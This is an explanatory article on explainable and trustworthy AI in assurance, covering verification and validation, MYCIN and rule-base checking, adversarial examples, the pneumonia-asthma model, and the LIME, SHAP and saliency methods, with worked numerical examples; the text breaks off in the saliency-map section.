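# Explainable and trustworthy AI in assurance research

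## What assurance, explanation and trustworthiness mean

AI assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence that an AI system behaves as intended where they use it. It covers the tests, inspections, arguments and records that a developer, buyer or regulator can use before relying on a system, and the checks that continue afterwards. Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods that give people an account of how or why a model produces its outputs. The two now overlap heavily. Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021) reported in *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* that explainable and trustworthy AI had come to dominate recent work on assurance.

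An explanation of why a system gave an answer can sometimes tell people a good deal about whether the answer is right, because it may expose a reason that nobody would accept. But a wrong answer can also be explained accurately, as when a teacher explains exactly how a pupil got a sum wrong.

The definitions of the main terms are not yet settled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave working definitions in its *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing. It was again asking the public how to define the terms in August 2026, with the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The definitions below stay close to NIST's.

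### Specification, verification, validation and testing

A specification states, before any checking is done, what a system must and must not do. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification. Validation means checking that both the system and its specification serve their intended purpose. NIST describes testing as a strictly specified, repeatable procedure for measuring some characteristic of a system. Verification and validation can both use tests, as well as other methods such as interviewing users.

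For example, the American voluntary standard for household smoke alarms, UL 217, includes the specification that an alarm must produce at least 85 dBA (decibels, weighted by frequency) ten feet from the horn, in a room of a set configuration. An engineer who hangs an alarm in such a room and measures its sound level is running a test for verification, to check whether the alarm meets that specification.

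But people buy smoke alarms to wake them in a fire, and few sleep in a room like the one specified in UL 217. Arthur Lee, an engineer at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, measured how much of an alarm's sound reached the bedrooms in three ordinary houses. Lee (2005) reported in *The Audibility of Smoke Alarms in Residential Homes* that closing a lightweight door reduced the sound by 10 to 20 dBA, and each storey reduced it by about 20 dBA. When the alarm sounded in a basement, about 30 dBA reached a second-floor bedroom with its door closed, which would most likely not wake an adult with good hearing. These results don't contradict UL 217, because Lee measured the sound in different rooms from the one it specifies.

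Even an alarm in the bedroom may not wake a child. In *Sleeping Children And Smoke Alarms*, Bruck and Bliss (2000) exposed 28 children aged 6 to 15 to an alarm that reached them at 89 dBA, on two nights in their own homes, and half of them slept through it at least once. Pitch matters a great deal. *Optimizing smoke alarm signals* (Smith, Kistamgari and Splaingard, 2020) found that the high-pitched tone common in American homes woke 149 of 150 adults from deep sleep, in a median of two seconds. In an earlier study by the same research group, the median time to wake for children aged 5 to 12 was over 300 seconds with that tone and four seconds with a low-pitched one.

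A high-pitched alarm can pass verification and still fail validation for children. The fault is then in the specification, which covers loudness but not pitch. The low-pitched tone became the US standard for sleeping areas in 2014.

Engineers can explain why a smoke alarm makes the sound it does, so nobody would call it a black box. Lee notes that manufacturers like piezoelectric horns because they produce a lot of sound on little power, and the horn in the tested alarm sounded at about 3,200 hertz. This explanation is true, but we can't tell from it whether the alarm will wake a nine-year-old. Researchers found that out by setting off alarms near sleeping children.

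### Why AI systems make people want explanations

Engineers of conventional safety-critical software start from requirements, refine them at each stage and verify the product against them. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a different process for machine learning, in which developers train a model on examples, measure its performance, then adjust and retrain it until the results satisfy them. Nobody specifies which pixel patterns indicate pneumonia, for example, so the most important step has no detailed specification. NIST accepts that some requirements are hard to make precise enough to verify, and that formal verification of large models (mathematical proof that they meet a specification) is not generally achievable. Evaluators often have to work with probabilities.

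McDermid and colleagues doubt that assurance of machine learning will ever be as rigorous as assurance of conventional software, and they think explainability may take on a larger role for that reason. When a machine takes over decisions from a person, showing how it makes them is one way to gain confidence that the handover was sound.

In safety-critical industries, developers use their evidence to support an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the argument is that the system is safe. An explanation can be one piece of the evidence in such a case.

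### Kinds of explanation

An interpretable model is simple enough for people to understand directly. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, suggest checking whether a person could take the same inputs and arrive at the same output in reasonable time. A short list of rules passes this check, but a large neural network does not. For models like that, people use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training.

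Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, and a global explanation accounts for the model as a whole. If a bank's model turns down a mortgage application, a local explanation might be that the applicant's short employment record weighed most heavily. A global explanation might be that income has the largest influence across all applications, or it might be a simpler model that imitates the complicated one. Many local explanations are feature attributions, which score each input's influence on the output.

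McDermid and colleagues say that local methods are far more common than global ones for complex models. This is awkward for assurance because a claim that a system is fit for use covers every case the system will be used on, not just the single case that a local explanation covers.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, whether or not it sounds convincing. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so faithfulness is not a problem. Post-hoc methods usually only approximate what the model computed, and Ward and Habli insist that explanations in safety-critical work be faithful as well as satisfying to their audience. They list several known problems with post-hoc methods: the methods do not capture causal relationships, quite different explanations can fit the same model equally well, and a small change to the input can change the explanation a lot.

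A system can be partly interpretable even when its component models are not. Ward and Habli discuss a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease, in which one neural network turns a retinal scan into a map of the tissues and another turns the map into a diagnosis. Neither network is interpretable, but a clinician can inspect the map, which is a normal part of making such a diagnosis, and see whether the system went wrong before or after producing it.

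People also want explanations for purposes that have little to do with checking accuracy. McDermid and colleagues mention giving informed consent, complying with the law and contesting a decision. A mortgage applicant who learns that their employment history counted against them knows what to dispute, which is useful even if the explanation doesn't show how often the bank's model is right.

### Trust and trustworthiness

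The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes trust as an attitude of the person who trusts and trustworthiness as a property of whatever they trust. Either can exist without the other. The entry also distinguishes two ways trust can be warranted. It is justified when, for example, it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when its object is trustworthy. The distinction concerns trust in people, but it also applies to technology. Parents who relied on a certified high-pitched alarm to wake their children had decent evidence for doing so, so their trust was justified, but it was not well-grounded because the alarm could not be trusted to wake them.

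Writers on AI mostly use "trustworthy AI" as an umbrella term for properties that would justify relying on a system, such as accuracy, robustness, fairness, transparency and accountability. This usage does not require a machine to have good will. Many philosophers would object to calling this trust, because they think trust involves more than reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an alarm clock, whose owner may be disappointed when it breaks but has not been betrayed.

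The UK government describes AI assurance as tools and techniques to measure, evaluate and communicate trustworthiness. Communication changes what people believe about a system, and it helps only if the measurement and evaluation were sound. Explanations are very good at changing beliefs, so they can increase trust in a system without making it more trustworthy. McDermid and colleagues warn that an interpretation presented as more rigorous or complete than it is will add to unjustified trust.

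### Correct, faithful, acceptable

Someone looking at an AI system's output and an explanation of it can ask whether the output is correct, whether the explanation is faithful, and whether the reason is acceptable.

Correctness, faithfulness and acceptability each require different evidence. To judge correctness, a person needs the truth from outside the model, such as a biopsy result or a record of whether the borrower repaid. To judge faithfulness, they need to compare the explanation with the model's actual computation. Acceptability is a judgement about medicine, law or fairness, and people have to make it. McDermid and colleagues draw on a philosophical distinction between descriptive explanations of how a model reached a prediction and normative explanations, which offer good reasons for a belief or a decision. XAI methods supply only the descriptive kind. A model gives weight to a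 feature because doing so produced accurate results in training, and the people who built the model have to judge whether the feature deserves that weight.

Whether an output is correct, whether its explanation is faithful to the model and whether the model's reasoning is acceptable are separate questions, as three invented cases show. In the first, a model correctly predicts that a borrower will default, and a feature attribution faithfully shows that it relied on the borrower's postcode. A regulator may still find that reason unacceptable. In the second, the model makes the same correct prediction and relies only on the postcode, but the attribution points to low income. The stated reason would be acceptable, but the explanation is unfaithful. In the third, a diagnostic model reports pneumonia on the basis of fever, cough and a shadow on the lung, but the patient has a tumour. The diagnosis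 is wrong, even though a faithful explanation would show reasoning that many doctors would accept.

In a real case from intensive care, McDermid and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict whether a patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 86.5% and 87.1%, but an attribution method called DeepLIFT showed large differences in which inputs they relied on. The less accurate network relied very little on age, gender or ethnicity, and more on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The other relied more on age and gender.

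That is useful to a regulator because it suggests better questions to ask, and accuracy figures would not have shown it. But the comparison depends on DeepLIFT being faithful to both networks, and it does not establish that the first network is fairer. According to the same paper, making a model blind to protected characteristics rarely removes the risk of bias. A doctor might also defend the use of age on medical grounds.

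### A constructed example: one model, two hospitals

The following example is constructed, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A model sorts chest X-rays into sick and healthy. Unknown to its developers, it ignores the lungs and reads only a small marker that staff sometimes place on the image: marker present means sick, marker absent means healthy. Half of the X-rays at each hospital come from sick patients. At hospital A the marker appears on 90% of sick images and 10% of healthy ones. At hospital B it appears on half of each. For 1,000 images per hospital the counts are:

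| | Sick, marker | Sick, no marker | Healthy, marker | Healthy, no marker | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 900 (90%) |
| Hospital B | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 500 (50%) |

The model scores 90% in a test at hospital A. That figure is correct, and new images from the same hospital would confirm it as long as the staff kept the same habits. But the test cannot distinguish this model from one that reaches the same accuracy by examining the lungs.

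A faithful explanation shows that the marker has all the influence on the model's answer and the lungs have none. Anyone who knows that a marker is not a symptom can reject that reason without data from a second hospital. But the explanation doesn't show how accurate the model is or which of its answers are right. At hospital A, the model labels 500 images as sick, always because of the marker, and 450 of those labels are correct. At hospital B, it labels images as sick for the same reason, and half of those labels are wrong.

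A test at hospital B gives 50%, no better than tossing a coin. This shows the failure but not its cause, since a different scanner or mix of patients could produce the same drop. The result alone also doesn't help predict what would happen at hospital C.

With the explanation and some counting, the staff at a new hospital can predict the model's accuracy before running it. If *s* is the share of sick images that carry the marker and *h* is the share of healthy images that do, the accuracy with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients is ½*s* + ½(1 − *h*). For example, if hospital C puts the marker on 70% of sick images and 30% of healthy ones, the model will be right 70% of the time. However, the prediction depends on the explanation being faithful. If an unfaithful method had highlighted the lungs, the developers would have had a 90% test result and a reassuring picture, and of the checks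 described here, only the test at hospital B would have contradicted this evidence.

A shortcut is a pattern, like the marker, that predicts the right answer in the test data but not in real use. Real X-ray models can depend on something similar. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well models carried over from one hospital system to another. According to *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026), the study found that performance varied between the systems and that the hospital an image came from could become a strong confounder, a factor that goes along with the disease in the data without being a sign of it.

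## Checking expert systems and neural networks before 2015

An expert system is a program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying rules that human specialists supplied. Batarseh and colleagues found in their survey that these systems were the main subject of assurance research until the early 1990s. One was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections.

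### Rules that served as reasons

MYCIN had a store of if-then rules and a rule interpreter, a program that decided which rules to try. One rule was that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is "strongly suggestive" evidence, rated 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. This rating, called a certainty factor, expresses how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

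The interpreter worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could identify one and treated each unknown condition in them as a new goal. It settled some of these goals with further rules and others with answers from the doctor.

A doctor using MYCIN could answer any of its questions with another question. In a sample consultation from Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints the rule it is trying. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and if the patient did not catch it in hospital, it probably belongs to a certain family of bacteria. A second WHY brings up the next rule in the chain, which uses the family to identify the organism. The doctor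 can also type HOW to see where an earlier finding came from. MYCIN prints the rule it used to conclude that the organism can grow without oxygen, but for the stain result, which the doctor entered, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

MYCIN produced these answers from a record of every goal and rule it had tried, including which rules failed and why, so the explanations were faithful to its reasoning.

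The same rules were also convenient to check. Each rule was made from a library of 60 building blocks, and each block had a template describing its parts. One program could use the templates to translate a rule into English for a doctor, and another could use similar templates to work out exactly when a rule would apply.

### MYCIN against the physicians

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the quality of MYCIN's advice by comparing it with physicians' decisions. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) used the same written summaries to recommend drugs for each case. The treatment each patient had actually received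 was included as a tenth prescription.

Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to at least five of the eight judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
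|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of five faculty | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it was only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member, and the test covered only ten cases. The results are good evidence that it performed about as well as specialists on this kind of case, but weak evidence that it was better. The doctors who had treated the patients also never missed a treatable organism, but they prescribed more freely, giving two or three drugs in six cases where one or none would have been enough.

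The judges often disagreed with each other. For one patient, MYCIN recommended penicillin, which four judges had also chosen. The other four wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

None of the judges saw MYCIN's reasons. The evidence that its advice was sound came entirely from comparing prescriptions, so the study would have had the same result if MYCIN had been unable to explain anything.

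### Checking the rules against each other

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, noted that even hundreds of test runs rarely guarantee that a rule base is free of errors. They wrote a program that directly examined the rules of ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised on cancer treatment.

Here is an invented set of four rules for choosing a drug dose:

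1. If the patient has had recent radiotherapy, then the patient is frail.
2. If the patient is frail, then give half the dose.
3. If the blood count is normal, then give the full dose.
4. If the blood count is low and the patient has not had recent radiotherapy, then give half the dose.

Radiotherapy and the blood count have two possible values each, so a table can cover every kind of patient:

| Recent radiotherapy | Blood count | Rules that apply | Dose |
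|---|---|---|---|
| No | Normal | 3 | Full |
| No | Low | 4 | Half |
| Yes | Normal | 1, 2, 3 | Half and full |
| Yes | Low | 1, 2 | Half |

The rules in the third row conflict because they give two different doses for the same patient. Suwa and colleagues considered conflict the only one of their types of inconsistency that is certain to be a real error. The table does not show which dose is right, so a doctor has to decide.

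A rule is redundant if removing it would never change a conclusion. None of these four rules is redundant, but a fifth rule giving half the dose after recent radiotherapy would be, because rules 1 and 2 already have that effect. Redundancy is harmless until somebody edits one version and forgets the other, except in a system with certainty factors, which can count the same evidence twice. The ONCOCIN checker would have missed this fifth rule because it did not follow chains of rules. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) describes this limitation.

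Circularity means that a chain of rules leads back to its start. A rule that anyone on half the dose is frail would form a loop with rule 2. Engineers at Lockheed included a search for such loops in their program CHECK, described in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*.

A gap is a situation that no rule covers. There are none here, but deleting rule 4 would leave the second row without a dose. A program that searches for gaps needs some knowledge of the subject, or it will report missing rules for impossible cases, such as pregnant men. The search also quickly becomes impractical, since 20 yes-or-no conditions produce a table of more than a million rows. But ONCOCIN's rules fell into small groups that the program could check separately, and it found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked.

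Preece and colleagues treated all these anomalies as symptoms of probable errors, and insisted that looking for them could not replace testing. In the example, suppose the designer resolves the conflict by limiting rule 3 to patients without recent radiotherapy. The rules now pass all four checks. They would still pass if someone swapped "half" and "full" throughout, even though the system would then give the full dose to the patients who need less.

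### What a trace of rules leaves out

Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, tried to teach medical students from its rules with a program called GUIDON. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) reported that MYCIN's explanations were surprisingly little use to a student. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug collects in developing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth, but the rule base did not include this reason. MYCIN could show that it had used the rule, but it could not help a student judge whether eight was the right age or when a dangerous infection might justify an exception. Physicians who followed such rules often struggled to justify them too.

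In 1979, Swartout recorded the questions that medical students and fellows asked while using a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug. One asked why the program was reducing the dose temporarily. Swartout had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program's designers had never included this explanation because the program worked without it. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares such programs to someone who bakes a good cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

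Swartout generated the advice program automatically from a written body of medical facts and methods, and kept a record of how each step followed from them. The resulting system, XPLAIN, could give a medical justification for a step, but its justifications could be no better than the facts people had put in.

A rule can be right even when its justification is false. Clancey mentions that medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists later discredited that account, but low glucose is still a sign of the disease.

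In the 1970s Clancey labelled a printout of Mycin's rules "What Mycin Knows". He later wrote that it would have been more accurate to label them as representations of what three doctors knew. By then he also expected less from rule justifications. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) called them after-the-fact design rationales, which help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it correct.

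### What learning from data removed

Developers build a neural network by choosing a structure of simple arithmetic operations, not by writing rules. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers in that structure, called weights, until the outputs fit the training examples. Even a small network for reading handwritten digits can have about 90,000 weights.

Learned models often have no detailed specification, so developers need something else to check them against. In medicine, they often try to match or beat human performance, as Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*. This standard is inconsistent because doctors' performance varies and they may disagree about the best treatment.

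MYCIN's judges had also disagreed with one another, so learning from data did not create the problem of disagreement. It did remove the chance to examine a system one rule at a time. A paediatrician can dispute the age limit in MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight, but has no grounds for disputing a single weight in a neural network.

The loss is especially awkward in aviation, where software standards such as DO-178C require traceability, meaning documented links between each requirement and the code that implements it. Inspectors can follow these links to find unimplemented requirements or code that no requirement calls for. In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) argue that a network's code is not comparable to ordinary code, and that engineers typically cannot break its requirements down into detailed ones. For example, nobody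 knows how to divide "recognise a pedestrian" into instructions for individual weights. Aravantinos and Diehl looked for substitutes that engineers could trace instead.

In a presentation on certifying machine learning, the aircraft systems maker Collins Aerospace (2023) called the traceability objectives irrelevant because neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices traceable to a specific requirement. The company made a similar criticism of coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have run. In ordinary software, a line that never runs may reveal a missing test or unwanted code. A neural network puts practically every input through the same operations, so a few tests can reach 100% coverage and still miss unintended behaviour.

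### Accurate but unstable

Developers could still measure how often a network was right on examples not used in training. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a network could do very well on this test and still fail after tiny changes to its input.

The researchers trained networks to read handwritten digits from images of 784 pixels. Two of the networks misclassified 1.64% and 1.54% of the test images and none of the training images. For each training image *x*, the researchers then searched for the smallest change *r* that would make the network *f* give a chosen wrong label *l*, so that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, while keeping the brightness of every pixel within its range of 0 to 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an approximate search.

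Changes to the images averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced one network's accuracy from 100% to zero, and changes averaging 0.065 did the same to a second. Random noise of 0.1, a larger change, caused no errors in either network. The researchers called the altered images adversarial examples. They also made them from photographs, where the changes were almost invisible, and got a well-known image classifier to label a series of different pictures as ostriches.

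Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness mainly to the networks' linearity, meaning that they largely add up weighted inputs. As a simplified example, suppose a score is the sum of 784 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every pixel by 0.05 in whichever direction raises the score adds 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical effect is only √784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.14. The chosen changes therefore have 28 times the effect of random changes of the same size. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, have since proved that image networks with random weights usually have adversarial examples at nearly the smallest possible distance.

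Models with readable weights can have the same weakness. Szegedy and colleagues also tested a simple linear classifier, which has a separate weight for each pixel and digit. Changes averaging 0.062 made it fail on every image.

The effect also carried over to a separately trained network. The researchers trained two networks on separate halves of the data, made adversarial examples for one, increased the perturbations to a strength of 0.1 and tested the other network on the results. It misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% of inputs with random noise of the same strength.

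Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie close to almost every test image but be so improbable that a test set rarely contains one. If so, collecting more test images in the usual way would not help much. Both digit networks would meet a specification that required only 98% accuracy on such images. To rule out adversarial examples, the specification would also have to require that no change below a certain size alters a correct answer, which testing a sample of changes cannot establish.

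## The first explanation methods and the errors they found, 2015 to 2019

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided that using them on patients would be too risky. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained that decision in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and analyzed some of the same data with a model that people could read.

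### A model that treated asthma as protection

On one set of patients, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.

A less accurate method in the project produced readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This is dangerous as medical advice, but it matched the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

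Test accuracy could not reveal the danger because the test patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care and 20% would die if they stayed at home. A model trained on hospital records will predict a 5% risk, which matches the death rate of about 5% among asthmatic patients in the test set. If a hospital then sends asthmatic patients home based on this prediction, 20% of them will die. To make that decision safely, the hospital needs to know the risk without intensive care, which the model does not predict. A safer model that gave these patients a high risk would probably have scored worse on the test.

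The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected this, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

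Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that was just as easy to correct and more accurate. They used a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, which calculates the probability of death *p* from a patient's features *x* like this:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve, learned from the data, that converts one feature into a risk score, and each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Adding one point to the total multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. Since the model only adds these scores together, a doctor can look at every curve as a graph and every pair as a heat map.

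The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died. The model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 features and ten for pairs of features. It had the highest AUC of the five methods compared, at 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests (large collections of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. It was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

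The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk for asthmatic patients. A doctor could delete that term, or redraw the graph so that asthma raised the risk, without changing the rest of the model.

In a keynote talk, Caruana (2017) argued that a hypothetical model trained on data from a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on test data, would not be safe to use unless a human expert could first understand and edit it.

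### LIME

Most models cannot be read in this way. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method that explains single outputs of any classifier, without access to its inner workings. They called it LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It has five steps:

1. Divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
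2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of the pieces removed. In a photograph, this means turning patches grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, so that errors on the closest copies count most. This is usually a sum with one number for each of a few pieces, and those numbers are the explanation.

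In symbols, the explanation of an input *x* is

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*) ]

Here *f* is the model under study and *G* is the set of simple models allowed as explanations. The term *L* measures how badly a simple model *g* imitates *f* near *x*, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. LIME picks the *g* with the lowest total. For the sums in step 5,

*L* = Σ πₓ(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

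where *z* is an altered copy, *z*′ is the list of pieces it still contains, and πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²) is its weight. *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues made the penalty infinite for any explanation with more than a chosen number of pieces.

The choice of pieces limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as retro, which no set of patches can explain because the colour is everywhere. A sum will also imitate the model poorly if the model behaves in a complicated way even close to *x*. To test whether LIME's explanations were faithful, they trained classifiers that used at most ten words in any product review, so the right explanation was known. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the classifiers had used.

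LIME also exposed a real fault in a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the test messages, but it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

To see how much this mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier's accuracy on them was 57.3%. A second version, trained after people had removed many of the irrelevant words, scored 69.0% on the web pages and 88.6% on the original test messages. Choosing by test accuracy would have favored the first classifier, even though it did worse on the web pages. People recruited online with no machine learning expertise were good at picking the better classifier after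 comparing explanations for a handful of messages.

In the paper's best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

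They then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two wrong ones were for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
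|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is large, and the students probably would not have become so sure about the snow without the explanations. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because the students saw explanations only for a bad classifier. Explanations might also have lowered their trust in a good one.

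Ribeiro and colleagues also thought an explanation could rightly increase trust in a model that had given a wrong answer. Google's Inception network labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and they considered the mistake reasonable because LIME showed that the network had relied on the fretboard.

### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's scores depend on its settings, such as how quickly the weights fall with distance. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) looked for a principled way to choose the scores. They noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one score for each feature, and the total should match the model's output. To choose the scores, they used Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

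The idea is to reveal the features to the model one at a time and record how much each one changes the output. The change usually depends on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders. Written as a formula, the value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*) ]

*F* is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The second is the change in output from adding *i* to *S*.

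Take a model with two features, *a* and *b*. With no features it outputs 0.2, with *a* alone 0.5, with *b* alone 0.4 and with both 0.9. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Change from *a* | Change from *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, then *b* | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| *b*, then *a* | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

So *a* scores 0.4 and *b* scores 0.3, and together they account for the whole difference of 0.7 between 0.2 and 0.9.

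Lundberg and Lee proved that these are the only scores of this form with three properties: the scores add up exactly to the output, a feature absent from the input scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

LIME does not guarantee this. In the two-feature example, suppose its weights are 1 for the full input, ½ for each copy with one feature and ¼ for the copy with none. The best-fitting sum then gives about 0.43 to *a* and 0.33 to *b*, and it predicts 0.88 for the full input, although the model's output is 0.9. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make LIME's procedure return the Shapley values. They called the resulting scores SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations.

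The uniqueness proof does not define what it means for a feature to be missing, and most models cannot run with half their inputs blank. For each group of features, SHAP uses the model's average output over the values that the other features might take, given the values in the group. That average is hard to compute, so common approximations treat the features as independent. For a model that uses age and years of employment, the average can then include 18-year-olds who have worked for thirty years. A model with 46 features, like the pneumonia model, also has more than 70 trillion groups, so software has to estimate the scores from a sample.

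Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with human intuition. In one test, 30 people divided the credit for a sickness score between two symptoms, fever and cough. The score was 5 if a patient had only one symptom, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with the other methods.

For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, the average of adding 5 when it comes first and subtracting 3 when it comes second. But curing the cough would raise this patient's score from 2 to 5. Someone who reads a positive value as "the output would be lower without this" will get the direction of the change wrong, even though the calculation is exact and the people in the test found such values natural.

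### Saliency maps and relevance propagation

LIME and SHAP can treat the model as a sealed box. For neural networks, researchers already had faster methods that use the network's own arithmetic. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculated how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the network's score for a class. This is the derivative of the score *S* with respect to the image *I*:

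*w* = ∂*S*/∂*I*, taken at the image in question

Displaying the size of *w* at each pixel gives a saliency map, which is brightest where small changes affect the score most. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation used in training. But a derivative describes how the score would change if the image changed slightly, not what produced the present score. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that when a model is very confident, the derivative can be close to zero for every part of the input.

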